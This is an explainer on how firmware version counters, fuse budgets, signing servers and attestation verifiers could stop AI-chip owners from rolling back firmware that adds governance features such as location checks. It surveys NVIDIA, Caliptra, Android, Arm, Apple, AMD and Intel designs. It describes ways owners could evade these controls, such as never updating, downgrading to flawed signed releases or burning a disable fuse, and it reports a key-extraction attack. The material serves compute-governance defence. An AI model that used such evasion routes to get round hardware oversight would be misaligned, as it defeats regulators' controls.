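# Firmware Downgrade Prevention and Version Counters for Enforcing Governance Features on AI Chips

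## Why a valid signature does not keep old firmware out

Downgrade prevention stops a device from going back to an older version of its low-level software. Makers of phones, game consoles and car computers have used it for years, mostly to keep repaired security holes from reopening. It has recently become relevant to AI policy because several proposals would have governments use features built into AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, to control them. Examples include a check on the chip's location and a licence without which the chip stops working. Such a feature serves a regulator or a treaty, and the chip's owner may want to remove it. If the manufacturer added it in a software update, the easiest way to remove it may be to undo the update.

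### Firmware, signatures and secure boot

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, have their own firmware. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a NIST draft finalised a year later, lists these processors among the highly privileged parts of a computer and warns that an attack on such firmware could leave a machine unable to start, or "bricked", until its manufacturer reprograms it.

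Manufacturers protect firmware with digital signatures. A manufacturer holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and builds the matching public key into every chip. To sign a firmware image it computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses the private key to turn that fingerprint into a signature. The chip can then run a test with three inputs:

Verify(public key, image, signature) → accept or reject

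Changing even one bit of the image makes the signature check fail, and nobody without the private key has a practical way to make a new signature that passes. Secure boot runs this check every time the chip starts. A small piece of permanent code runs first and checks the next piece of firmware before handing over control, and that piece checks the one after it.

Suppose a chip arrives with firmware version 5, which has no location check. The manufacturer later releases version 6, which adds one. The example is invented, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly proposes that states have AI chips report their location and lock themselves if someone tampers with them, and holds that firmware updates could add these features without any redesign of the hardware. The chip's owner installs version 6 and then regrets installing it.

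The owner can try to edit version 6 to remove the location check, but secure boot rejects the edited image because it no longer matches its signature. The owner can also try reinstalling an unmodified copy of version 5. Secure boot still accepts this image because the manufacturer signed it and neither the image nor the key has changed since. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes both attacks on a licensing feature and explains that secure boot stops modified firmware, but older signed firmware needs a separate defence. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a documentation page for the company's automotive computers, also notes that outdated software still has credentials that pass secure boot.

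A signature check does not take the firmware's age into account. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) lists separate decisions a device has to make about an update, including whether to trust the author, whether the file is corrupt, and whether the update is older than the firmware already running. Signatures and trusted keys settle the first two, but the third needs a sequence number.

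On PCs, old software keeps running after the certificate behind its signature expires, and the expiry closes one of the channels for blocking that software. A certificate is a signed statement about who holds a key, and it often carries an expiry date. The Microsoft certificates that underpin secure boot on most PCs date from 2011 and began to expire in June 2026. Debian (2026), the project behind a widely used version of Linux, told its users that their machines would almost certainly keep starting, because under the specification for secure boot on PCs, computers are expected to ignore the dates and check only the signatures. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a Windows computer that misses the new certificates still starts and runs normally but can no longer receive fixes for the early start-up process or new revocations, which are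 instructions to reject particular old software.

There are decent reasons for ignoring dates. A date check needs a clock that the attacker cannot set back, and many chips have none when they start. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, makes expiry an optional field for devices with a trustworthy source of time. It also advises manufacturers to leave expiry off the last firmware they issue, since a device may outlive the company that supports it.

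### Protection for the owner, and against the owner

Engineers designed downgrade protection to keep known security holes closed for the owner's benefit. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes the typical case, in which an attacker with temporary control of a phone installs an older, weaker version of Android, restarts into it, and uses its flaws to keep control of the phone. PSA Certified, a certification scheme for connected devices, points out in *Implementing the 10 Security Goals* that this is less work than finding a new flaw. The same guidance recommends that rollback remain possible for recovery, with authorisation, and cites NIST's observation that some organisations want to be able to return to an earlier version when an update breaks something important. Moran and colleagues go further in the owner's favour by classing as a threat any change to a device's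 behaviour that its owner or operator has not approved, including a manufacturer's update that removes a feature for which the owner bought the device.

In AI governance, the person who wants the old version may be the chip's owner. Version 6 could itself be the threat under Moran and colleagues' definition, and the person trying to remove it has the chip in hand and as much time as they like. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that manufacturers do not typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

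### Remote attestation and three defences

A regulator cannot tell from a distance which firmware a chip is running, and the owner's word may not be enough. With remote attestation, the chip signs a report stating its identity and the firmware it is running. In the scheme Petrie describes, each chip holds its own private key and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public keys. Whoever requests the report normally sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report. A report that the chip is running version 6 today does not rule out a return to version 5 tomorrow. Petrie therefore wants reports to state the oldest version that the chip would still accept, and suggests adding that field where it is missing. Attestation does not block anything by itself, so someone has to check the report and withhold something from a chip that fails.

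A version counter is a number stored in the chip that can only rise. It is usually kept in fuses, one-time programmable bits that by design can't be cleared once set. Every firmware image carries a security version number that is covered by its signature. This number is separate from the release number, and the manufacturer raises it only when older images must stop working. If *s* is the image's security version number and *c* is the counter, the chip runs the image only when the signature is valid and *s* ≥ *c*. Suppose version 5 has *s* = 1 and version 6 has *s* = 2. While the counter is at 1, both versions run, even on a chip that already has version 6 installed. Raising the counter to 2 permanently blocks version 5. MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections*, guidance from an American non-profit research organisation, describes two ways to time this step. The chip can raise the counter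 by itself once version 6 has passed the start-up checks. This gives an attacker no time to reinstall version 5, but the user can't return to it if version 6 turns out to be faulty. Alternatively, the chip can wait for a secure message from a management service. This allows a trial period but keeps version 5 usable until the message arrives, so an owner who prefers version 5 has good reason to block the message. Under both schemes, the manufacturer can still bring back old code by reissuing it with a new security version number.

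Under a minimum-version policy, a device, server or verifier refuses firmware below a stated version. Apple applies such a policy at installation. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, an iPhone about to install system software sends Apple's server a fingerprint of each part, its chip identifier and a random number, and the server signs the request only if Apple still permits that version. The identifier prevents the owner from reusing another phone's approval, and the random number prevents the owner from saving an approval for later. The maker of the chip in the example could stop approving version 5 in the same way at any time, but every installation would need a connection to the server. After installation, a verifier can apply a similar rule by denying a service to any chip whose attestation report shows version 5.

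A revocation list is a signed list of firmware images, keys or component generations that a device must refuse. Windows computers keep one alongside a list of what they accept; Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* calls these databases DBX and DB, respectively. To block version 5, the manufacturer would add that version's fingerprint to the list and send the list to every chip. Unlike a counter, which blocks every version below a set number, a list can block a single bad release. But a chip will still accept version 5 if it never receives the updated list, or if its owner restores a copy made before version 5 was added.

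### Going back, never updating, and unsigned firmware

An owner who wants to be free of the location check has three courses open, and the defences against them differ.

A version counter stops a chip owner from going back to old firmware after updating. Once the counter has risen to 2, the chip will not start version 5, which carries a lower counter value, even if the owner reinstalls it. This works only if the counter has risen, so Petrie would have chip owners prove that by attestation. It also depends on version 6 being sound. The chip will still run any signed release whose value is at or above the counter, and Petrie notes that a single flawed release could therefore remain exploitable indefinitely on chips that stopped updating before the fix. If someone finds a way around the location check in version 6, the manufacturer has to issue version 7 and raise the counter again.

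An owner can defeat the counter without an attack by never updating. If version 5 stays installed, nothing raises the counter, and the chip works as it did when it was new. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, calls the hostile version of this an indefinite freeze attack, in which someone keeps feeding an update system old files so that it never finds the new ones. Moran and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which someone gives version 5 to a device that has been offline for a long time on, say, version 4, when version 6 is already out. The device accepts version 5 as current because it is newer than the installed version. They propose showing the user an expiry date and asking for confirmation. They add that this doesn't work if the user is the attacker, and suggest an online check instead, such as a trusted time server.

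For AI chips, much of the answer to this second course lies outside the firmware. Petrie proposes that manufacturers raise the counter on new chips in the factory. For chips already sold, he suggests legal compulsion or, failing that, making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. CNAS proposes a hardened security module that would stop a chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date, and says that current AI chips have some but not all of the parts for this. Offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds an unspent signed licence, does not restrict chips still running version 5, because that version has no code that checks for a licence.

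Secure boot, rather than downgrade protection, is responsible for blocking unsigned firmware. If an owner gets a chip to run code that no accepted key ever signed, the start-up check has a flaw or somebody has bypassed it. A stolen signing key has much the same effect, except that the forged firmware passes the check. A version counter is little help against a thief with the key, who can write any security version number into the image before signing it. So a report that hobbyists have run their own software on a device is not, by itself, evidence that its downgrade protection failed. Downgrades can still play a part, since installing an old signed version with a known vulnerability is often the easiest way to get unsigned code running.

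### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Design documents describe how a mechanism should work and which attacks its designers considered. They cannot show that any product implements it properly, and their assumptions may not suit governance. Moran and colleagues, for example, excluded threats from physical access. Vendor documents record what a manufacturer claims, often in a single sentence. Petrie concluded from a short passage in a product brief that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has rollback protection, but he could not tell from that passage how much secure memory the chip had left for recording licences.

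Consoles and phones provide evidence that documents cannot, because their owners have spent years trying to break the protections on devices in their own possession. However, these devices differ from data-centre chips in design and price, and successful breaks are more likely to be reported than abandoned attempts. Laboratory tests can prove that a given protection fails under a given attack. A test that finds no failure proves much less, and one success on a bench does not show whether anyone could repeat it on thousands of chips. Reports from users harmed by a blocked downgrade show that such harm happens and how, but rarely how common it is. Policy proposals show what their authors want from the mechanism and what they assume about it. Petrie estimates that a reasonably robust version of his licensing firmware would take six months of work, but he calls this a rough estimate, and he made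 it without access to the chips' internal designs.

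## Design documents: version counters held in fuses

Published designs for version counters use nearly the same check, but they differ on who may raise the counter and who may switch it off. Those differences matter more when the counter has to stop the device's own owner from downgrading the firmware. In the running example, version 5 has security version number 1, and version 6, which adds the location check, has number 2.

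### From power-on to a raised counter

When the chip powers on, its permanent start-up code reads the fuses to get the counter's value, *c*. It then reads the security version number, *s*, from the signed part of the first firmware image's header. According to NVIDIA's documentation for DRIVE, its range of automotive computers, storing the number in the header lets the chip read it without loading and running the image. The chip starts the image only if *s* ≥ *c*, and if *s* > *c*, it may afterwards raise *c* to *s*.

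When a DRIVE computer rejects firmware, it either switches to a second copy of its boot software or enters a recovery mode, depending on which stage failed and how its maker configured it.

Once the first image is running, it makes the same comparison for the next one before loading it. Some DRIVE components add a self-check, in which an image compares its own number with the fuses after it starts. A self-check gives weaker protection because it works only if the old release already included a working self-check. For the firmware of its Falcon control processors, NVIDIA documents only the self-check and lists the loader's check as still "to be determined".

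Many devices keep two copies of their firmware in separate slots so that a working copy remains if an update fails. Raising the counter to 2 as soon as version 6 started in one slot would disable version 5 in the other, leaving no backup if version 6 turned out to be faulty. NVIDIA's DRIVE bootloader avoids this by raising the counter only to the lower of the two slots' numbers. With version 6 in slot A and version 5 in slot B, that is min(2, 1) = 1, so the counter stays where it is. It rises to 2 only after both slots hold version 6. Until then, a chip can run version 6 routinely and still have a usable copy of version 5.

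Android Verified Boot, the start-up check on Android phones, deals with the same problem by raising the stored minimum only after a new version has passed a trial run. The phone then marks that version's slot as successful, and the bootloader raises the minimum the next time it starts from that slot.

### Automatic and commanded raising

In both of these designs, the device raises the counter by itself. With commanded raising, it waits for a message from a management service. The owner has a reason to block that message, and MITRE also describes an attacker who blocks it to harm the owner, since a device that needs the message before it accepts new firmware would never begin operating. Anyone who can forge increments could do lasting damage by setting the counter above every existing release, which would leave the device unable to start. MITRE considers the risks serious enough that designers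 should ask whether rollback protection suits their product at all.

*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes how AMD's server processors raise their minimum firmware version on command under SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for shielding a cloud customer's virtual machine from the company that runs the server. The processor tracks a current version, which is the firmware now running, and a committed version, which is the oldest it will accept. Loading new firmware changes only the current version. The new firmware remains provisional until the processor receives a separate command, SNP_COMMIT, which raises the committed version. The processor's attestation report includes both versions, and Powell recommends that customers judge a machine by the committed one.

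Petrie wanted reports from AI chips to include such a number. A regulator who could read it might reject a chip that runs version 6 but still allows a downgrade to version 5. If the regulator controlled something the owner needed, the owner would then have a reason to send the command.

Caliptra, an open design for a security block that chip makers can build into their processors, puts the command to raise a version counter inside the firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, which covers Caliptra's counters, allows a signed list to give each component a security version and a minimum version for the chip to burn into fuses. A component numbered 10 might come with a minimum of 7, so that versions 7 to 9 remain usable until a later list sets a higher minimum. The owner has no separate command to block, but can keep the minimum from rising by not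 installing the later list. The minimum can be lower than the current version only for extra components that the chip maker chooses to list. For Caliptra's own firmware, and for the signed manifest that covers the whole chip, the counter rises to the image's own number whenever that number is higher.

### Why the counter is unary

A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back, so fuses can't count in ordinary binary. In binary, 1 is 01 and 2 is 10, so moving from 1 to 2 would mean resetting the right-hand bit to 0. Burning only the left-hand bit would produce 11, which is 3, and the chip would then reject version 6 as well as version 5.

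Designers therefore use a unary code, in which the value is the number of bits set. A four-bit counter runs through 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111, and every step burns one more fuse. NVIDIA calls this a thermometer code. CHIPS Alliance calls it "one-hot", a term that elsewhere usually means a code with exactly one bit set. CHIPS Alliance also points out that, with unary counting, a power cut during a burn can never lower the value, and the chip can finish the burn at the next start.

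The drawback of a unary counter is its size, because *n* fuses allow only *n* steps, whereas a binary number of the same length could reach 2ⁿ − 1. The microcontroller maker Microchip documents a counter with 255 fuses that the hardware converts into an 8-bit number.

Binary still works for a value that the manufacturer writes only once, and DRIVE combines binary and unary codes. NVIDIA burns a 7-bit binary number, from 0 to 127, into the chip on the production line, and software cannot change it. A separate 32-bit unary field can be burned after sale. The chip adds the two values, so a chip that leaves the factory at 5 and later burns three fuses has a counter of 8. New chips can therefore start with a high minimum without using the fuses meant for later. This would suit Petrie's proposal that manufacturers raise the counter in the factory.

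Microchip also has a design without a unary counter, described in *Anti-Rollback*. Each update that raises the minimum version writes a new record into one-time programmable memory, and the start-up code treats the highest version number it finds as the minimum. The device maker has to lock each record, and a record takes far more space than a single bit. If the start-up code finds no record, it runs any version, even with the protection switched on.

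### The fuse budget

A fuse counter can be incremented only a fixed number of times, and redundancy makes each increment use more fuses. CHIPS Alliance recommends storing each bit three times and treating it as set if any of the three copies reads as 1. It prefers this to a majority vote because fuses are far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to flip to 1 by themselves. Error-correcting codes don't work here because their check bits would have to change with every increment, sometimes from 1 to 0, which fuses don't allow.

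For a counter with 32 steps, the sum is:

32 steps × 3 copies = 96 fuses

If the manufacturer raises the counter three times a year, its 32 steps last 32 ÷ 3 ≈ 10.7 years. That would probably outlast an AI chip's commercial life, but the rate is an assumption, and the number of steps varies widely between designs. DRIVE gives each of its Falcon processors a 16-bit field, which would last a little over five years at the same rate. Caliptra's optional counters for extra components occupy 32 bits each. Storing each step in triplicate leaves room for ten steps, or just over three years, and the sample configuration that CHIPS Alliance prints has only eight.

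Some chips do not have enough fuses to give every component its own counter. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes how the company's Jetson modules, used in robots and other embedded devices, work around this limit. A signed configuration table holds the minimum versions for most components, and only the table has its own fuses, 128 in total. The early boot code checks the table's version against the fuses, then uses the table to check everything else. To block an old version of one component, the device maker has to issue a new table that raises both the component's minimum version and the table's own version number. If the maker forgets to raise the table's number, the old table remains valid, and anyone who reinstalls it restores the old minimums. About fifteen components share the table's 128 version steps, although one new table can raise several minimums at once.

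On a chip with governance features, ordinary security fixes and repairs to the governance feature would both use up the counter's limited steps. Determined owners could exhaust them faster by finding new ways around the location check, since the manufacturer would need another step to block each one. Any licences that the chip recorded in fuses, as Petrie's scheme might require, would compete with the counter for fuse memory.

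The chip continues to work after its last fuse is burned. According to CHIPS Alliance, it keeps enforcing the highest minimum version number but can no longer raise it. New releases still run if their number is high enough. However, Caliptra rejects component images whose number exceeds the counter's range, so with a range of 32, every further release must use the number 32. If the first of these releases has a flawed location check, the counter can't stop the owner from going back to it.

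CHIPS Alliance expects counters to run out only rarely, because a component's version can advance without raising the minimum version allowed. This reasoning is weaker when the manufacturer is trying to restrain the chip's owners, since it would want to raise the minimum after every successful break. The manufacturer could also revoke the signing key, but that would block everything signed with it, and revocations are limited. CHIPS Alliance's documentation for Caliptra's start-up code lists only four bits for revoking the manufacturer's elliptic-curve keys, one of the key types Caliptra accepts.

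### Four specifications compared

DRIVE, Android Verified Boot, Arm's Trusted Firmware and Caliptra all compare *s* with *c*, but they give control of the counter to quite different parties.

| Design | Where the minimum sits | Room | What raises it | Who can keep protection off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DRIVE | Fuses | 32 steps after sale for the first boot stage | The bootloader | The device maker, by never opting in |
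| Android Verified Boot | Tamper-evident storage | A 64-bit number | The bootloader, after a successful start | The owner, by unlocking the phone |
| Arm Trusted Firmware | The chip maker decides | The chip maker decides | Start-up code, on a certificate signed with a suitable key | Whoever builds the firmware, by leaving out trusted boot |
| Caliptra | Fuses | 128 steps for its own firmware | Permanent start-up code, on a signed image | Anyone able to burn the disable fuse |

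**NVIDIA DRIVE.** The company that builds the chip into a car computer must burn a one-bit opt-in fuse to enable rollback protection in the field. Until it does, the bootloader skips the step that raises the counter. Before burning any fuse, the bootloader also checks that two supply voltages and the chip's temperature are within the range needed for burning. If any of them is out of range, the computer continues booting with the old counter and tries again at the next boot.

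This is sensible in a car, where a failure to start could be worse than a delay in closing an old security hole. For a governance feature, it means that a successful update to version 6 does not prove that the counter has risen. The bootloader passes the operating system a status, such as "updated", "failed" or "no_option" (nobody has burned the opt-in fuse). This helps an honest operator diagnose problems, but the owner controls the operating system, so a regulator would want the status in a signed report.

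NVIDIA describes the check of the opt-in fuse as "software enforced only", so any software with access to the counter's fuses could presumably burn them. To prevent what NVIDIA calls malicious over-ratcheting, the bootloader locks fuse burning before it hands control to the operating system, but only if the device maker has also burned a separate security-mode fuse.

Rollback protection often has to be turned on separately. On Jetson modules, raising the table's counter is off by default. Qualcomm's *QFPROM fuses* lists a separate fuse that enables rollback protection at start-up. The RP2350, a microcontroller, has a 48-step counter, but according to RS-Key, a project that builds on the chip, images without a rollback number still start until somebody burns another fuse that makes the number compulsory. So when a data sheet lists anti-rollback fuses, a buyer or regulator still has to find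 out whether anyone has turned the protection on.

**Android Verified Boot.** Android stores its minimum versions as ordinary numbers in what its documentation calls tamper-evident storage, meaning that the phone can detect whether the operating system has altered them. *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, from the documentation of the widely used open-source bootloader U-Boot, describes one example in which the OP-TEE security software stores the minimums in RPMB, a protected area of the phone's flash memory. Because the phone can rewrite this storage, Android doesn't need unary counting and has no fuse budget. Android's sample code uses 64-bit version numbers, and one sample configuration uses the date of the latest security patch as the version number.

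A phone can store several of these minimums for different parts of its software, and it accepts an image only if each of the image's version numbers meets the matching minimum. Android recommends raising the numbers regularly, because a number that the manufacturer never sets defaults to 0, and the check then blocks nothing. The system was optional for manufacturers when it was introduced. According to XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie*, Google made it compulsory in the next release, Android Pie, but only for phones that launched with that release.

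Android also lets owners switch the protection off on phones that support unlocking. The owner has to confirm the change in person, typically by pressing buttons on the phone. Unlocking erases the owner's data and resets every stored minimum to zero, so the phone can then start with an old version. The phone also shows a warning at each start. This is reasonable when the protection exists for the owner's benefit, because a thief or malware can't unlock the phone without the owner noticing. On an AI chip, unlocking would let the owner bypass a governance feature. The chip could use Android's version comparison but would have to leave out the unlocking.

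Arm Trusted Firmware is an open-source project that supplies reference start-up code for Arm processors. Arm's *TBB*, the change that added rollback protection to the code, put the version numbers in signed certificates that accompany the firmware. If a certificate's number is lower than the stored counter, the processor halts start-up. One counter covers the "trusted world", the isolated part of the processor that handles security, and another covers everything else.

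According to Trusted Firmware's *tbbr*, only a certificate signed with the root-of-trust key, the key at the top of the chain, can raise the trusted counter. Certificates for ordinary firmware can raise the other counter. The code comment in Trusted Firmware's *Merge pull request #785 from dp-arm/dp/nvcounter* explains that the stricter rule for the trusted counter prevents a compromised lower-level certificate from raising it so high that the device becomes unusable. Arm thus addresses MITRE's concern about forged increments by reserving control of the trusted counter for the best-protected key.

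The same change also fixed a bug. The earlier code applied the root-key rule to both counters, but certificates for ordinary firmware never carry a root-key signature, so they could not raise their own counter. The processor still refused images below the minimum, but the minimum did not rise when it should have. A test that checked only for those refusals would have missed the bug.

With only two counters, components have to share them, so raising a counter to block one component's old versions can require new version numbers for other components. A developer on Trusted Firmware's mailing list asked why the code does not give each image its own counter, and pointed out that the Arm specification behind the two-counter scheme had since been retired. Trusted Firmware's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, which covers the project's code for microcontrollers, recommends a separate counter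 for every image that the manufacturer can update independently.

Trusted Firmware leaves counter storage to the chip maker, and a working product depends on it. In a copy of the code kept by OpenWrt, a Linux project for routers, the counters on Arm's own development boards are read-only, and the function for raising them only returns an error. One microcontroller test board lacks suitable memory, so it uses a software imitation instead. Trusted Firmware's *Platform* warns against using the imitation in real products and calls it critical to keep the counters in memory on the chip itself or in one-time programmable memory.

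**Caliptra.** Of these four designs, Caliptra has the closest connection to AI hardware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) names AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the founding companies and lists data-centre graphics processors among the intended uses. This does not show that any particular AI chip contains Caliptra. The specification reached version 1.0 in March 2024, and version 2.0, from July 2025, added a larger subsystem with its own control processor.

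Caliptra has 128 fuses for the version counter of its own firmware and another 128 for the manifest that covers the whole chip. Only the permanent start-up code burns these fuses. It does so only for signed images and before any replaceable firmware runs, so an attacker who takes over the running firmware can't increase the counters. Caliptra also has a field that sets a maximum for the manifest's version number. The counters keep their values when the chip changes owners, so a buyer of a used chip inherits the previous owner's minimum versions.

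Caliptra's switch works in the opposite direction from NVIDIA's. Protection is on from the start, and burning a single fuse turns it off, after which the chip neither rejects old images nor raises any counter. CHIPS Alliance intends this for development and manufacturing, and insists that nobody should burn the fuse on production devices. It recommends that the start-up code enforce this rule by checking the chip's lifecycle stage. A chip maker that skipped this check would be relying on its production staff and on whatever else restricts access to the fuse. For a governance feature, it would matter a great deal whether an owner could access this fuse, because burning it would permanently remove the chip's minimum version requirement.

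Protection for extra components is optional. If the chip maker supplies no list of component versions, or lists a component without assigning it a fuse slot, Caliptra skips the individual version check and continues to start. The version number of the chip-wide manifest still applies. A chip maker that put the location check in a separate component would have to give that component its own fuse slot or raise the manifest's version number with every important fix.

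### Keys tied to a version

A counter stops old firmware from starting. A different design lets it start but denies it secrets that belong to newer versions. The chip gives each security version number *v* its own key, K(*v*), and links the keys in a chain:

K(*v*) = H(K(*v* + 1))

H is a hash function, so it is easy to compute, but there is no known practical way to reverse it. The chip stores only a root secret at the top of the chain. At start-up, the chip's permanent code applies H repeatedly until it reaches the key for the installed version, and passes on only that key.

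In the example, version 6 receives K(2). It can compute K(1) = H(K(2)), so it can still read data that version 5 encrypted. Version 5 receives K(1) and would have to invert H to get K(2). An owner who returns from version 6 to version 5 therefore loses access to anything the chip encrypted under K(2), and no fuse has to change.

AMD uses such a chain for remote attestation in SEV-SNP. In earlier generations of its encryption technology, the key that signed attestation reports never changed, and the firmware version was just an entry in the report. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and forge a report for any version. Updating the firmware did not fix this, because the key stayed the same.

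With SEV-SNP, AMD introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Powell describes it as a combination of a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of four components (two layers of the security processor's own software, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode). Each version number has 8 bits, so it ranges from 0 to 255. Shen and Qin reconstructed how the EPYC Milan processor derives the key. The permanent code uses the root secret as the value for version 255 and hashes it repeatedly to get the values for lower versions. Before the next layer of firmware starts, the permanent code locks the root secret and erases all the values above the installed version. The next layer repeats the procedure with its own version number, starting from the seed it received. An extra hash between layers, with a block of zeros added to the input, keeps each layer's chain separate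 from the next.

AMD issues a certificate for the resulting key, so anyone who receives a report can check that it came from a genuine chip with those versions. Old firmware cannot produce a signature that matches the certificate for a newer version, even if an attacker fully controls it. Newer firmware can sign as an older version, and AMD uses this to let a server's operator report a lower version for a while after an update, so that customers whose systems do not yet recognise the new version are not cut off. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a related key that belongs to a cloud provider instead of a single chip and also depends on the firmware version.

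SEV-SNP resembles AI governance more closely than most downgrade protection does, because its designers assumed that the company running the server might be hostile. But Shen and Qin note that the usual security model for this kind of technology excludes physical attacks. The scheme also depends on the root secret. Shen and Qin say they extracted it from EPYC Milan processors using software alone, which allowed them to forge valid reports for any firmware version.

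Even with the secret intact, version-bound keys do not stop a chip from computing. An owner who goes back to version 5 can still train a model if the training needs nothing that K(2) protects. These keys can support a governance feature only if something the owner wants, such as a licence or access to a service, depends on the newer key.

### Where the protection stops

A version counter restricts only the software that an earlier stage of start-up checks against it. DRIVE's counters cover the boot software up to the ramdisk, the small temporary file system from which the guest operating system starts, but not the drivers and applications that load later. Powell's account of SEV-SNP likewise leaves the host's device drivers, the cloud management software and the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, out of the list of versioned components. AMD can leave them out because it designed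 the encryption to hold even when all that software is hostile.

A governance feature may not run entirely in the firmware that the counter protects. Suppose the location check ran partly in a driver on the host computer. The owner could keep version 6 of the firmware, which satisfies the counter, and install an older driver without the check. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to move the whole check into the firmware or make the firmware reject old drivers.

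Another limit is that the CHIPS Alliance specification assumes a weaker attacker than the owner of an AI chip. The assumed attacker controls how firmware reaches the chip, for instance through the flash memory or a network server. The owner also controls the power supply, the cooling and the chip itself. The comparison of *s* with *c* is sound only if the chip reads its fuses correctly even while someone is interfering with it.

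Petrie's warning about flawed releases also applies to chips with up-to-date firmware. Suppose the manufacturer issues versions 6, 7 and 8, all with a security version number of 2, and someone then finds a way to bypass version 6's location check. An owner who has installed version 8 can go back to version 6, because its number still equals the counter. The manufacturer can prevent this by issuing version 9 with the number 3 and getting chips to raise their counters, but that uses up a step and also takes versions 7 and 8 away from owners who never meant to evade anything. If it waits and combines several fixes into one step, the fuses last longer and owners can still return to versions 7 and 8 in the meantime, but version 6 also stays usable.

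## Design documents: minimum versions enforced by a server or verifier

A manufacturer can also enforce a minimum version without burning a fuse. Its server can refuse to approve the installation of old firmware, or a verifier can read the version in a chip's attestation report and deny the chip's owner something they need. Either way, editing a list is enough to raise the minimum or lower it again. But the device or the verifier has to learn the current minimum from outside, and the owner may control the connection.

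### Apple's approval for each installation

Apple's server approves an installation on an iPhone by signing the software's fingerprints together with the phone's chip identifier (ECID). At start-up, the phone checks that the signature is Apple's and that the software in its storage, combined with its own ECID, matches what Apple signed. According to Apple's glossary, the ECID is not secret. It doesn't need to be, because an approval issued for one phone fails on every other phone.

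The phone's request also includes a random number, which prevents the owner from reusing a saved approval. Suppose an owner gets an approval for version 5 in January and keeps a copy. Apple stops approving version 5 in March, and in June the owner tries to go back to it from version 6. Without the random number, the January approval would still work, since its signature, ECID and fingerprints are all correct. But the phone generates a new number for each installation and rejects any approval issued for a different number. This works only if the owner can't choose or predict the number, because a phone that repeated its January number would accept the January approval again. Apple explains what the number is for but gives no record of attempts to defeat it, so its account doesn't show how well the design has held up against determined owners.

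Apple's platform security guide of January 2026 describes the same exchange and compares it with a version counter. In its example, a computer has "security epoch" 1 on record when the current epoch is 5. If the computer relies only on that record, it will accept software from epoch 2, which is newer than epoch 1 but long out of date. A fuse counter that has not risen for years has the same problem. Apple's server has the current epoch on record and can refuse to sign anything older.

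However, the server approves a version only at installation, so a phone already running version 5 can keep booting it after Apple stops approving it. Like a fuse counter, this method does not affect an owner who never updates.

Macs with Apple's own processors use the iPhone's system by default, under a setting called Full Security. The owner can switch to Reduced Security, which lets the Mac run older versions of macOS by accepting a general signature that comes with the operating system, works on any Mac and doesn't expire. To make the change, the owner has to hold down the power button and enter a recovery mode, which malware can't do. iPhones don't accept general signatures. An AI chip with a governance feature would need the iPhone's rule, because the Mac's safeguards stop everyone except the owner from downgrading.

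An attacker could roll back the Mac's security setting itself by restoring an old settings file that allowed Reduced Security. To prevent this, the Mac keeps an anti-replay value in a separate secure storage component and accepts a settings file only if it contains the same value. Apple therefore relies on a small piece of protected memory inside the device even though it also uses a signing server.

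Apple also makes some security fixes removable. Since version 26.1, its operating systems have supported small patches, called Background Security Improvements, for components such as the Safari browser. The user can remove all of them and return to the last full update, and Apple can withdraw the latest one if it causes problems. This is convenient when a patch breaks an application, but a manufacturer could not deliver a location check this way, because the owner could remove the check without downgrading anything else.

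### Refusing service to old firmware

With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a verifier enforces the minimum version. SGX, a feature of some Intel processors, runs a program inside an "enclave", an area meant to be isolated from the rest of the computer. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect whole virtual machines in a similar way. Before sending an enclave anything sensitive, a customer can request an attestation report and check whether the processor has the latest security fixes.

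The check compares two sets of security version numbers. The processor's certificate contains 16 of them for its components, each from 0 to 255, and one more for part of Intel's attestation software. Intel publishes a signed list of levels, each with its own minimum numbers and a status. The verifier goes down the list and stops at the first level *L* where

*sᵢ* ≥ *Lᵢ* for every component *i*

and then reads that level's status. One outdated component is enough to push a processor down to a lower level. For TDX, the verifier also compares a further set of numbers from the report itself. Intel's documentation includes a sample TDX list with two levels that differ in a single number. A machine that meets every other requirement is "UpToDate" if this number is 11 or more and "OutOfDate" if it is between 5 and 10. Below 5 it matches no level, and Intel treats it as unsupported.

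A processor with "OutOfDate" status still runs. Only whoever checks the status can impose a penalty, for example by withholding a decryption key, network access or approval for a transaction. As with AMD's version-bound keys, this doesn't constrain an owner who can train a model without any of those things.

Verifiers also have reasons to be lenient. Intel's *Platform TCB*, a guide for customers who write their own acceptance rules, notes that cloud companies need time to update all their machines, so an out-of-date status is fairly common just after a security release. Intel warns elsewhere that changing the status immediately could deny service to a large share of a customer's users. One of the guide's sample rules sets an earliest acceptable date for a machine's security level, and another accepts an out-of-date machine until seven months after that date. A third accepts or rejects machines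 according to which security advisories apply to them.

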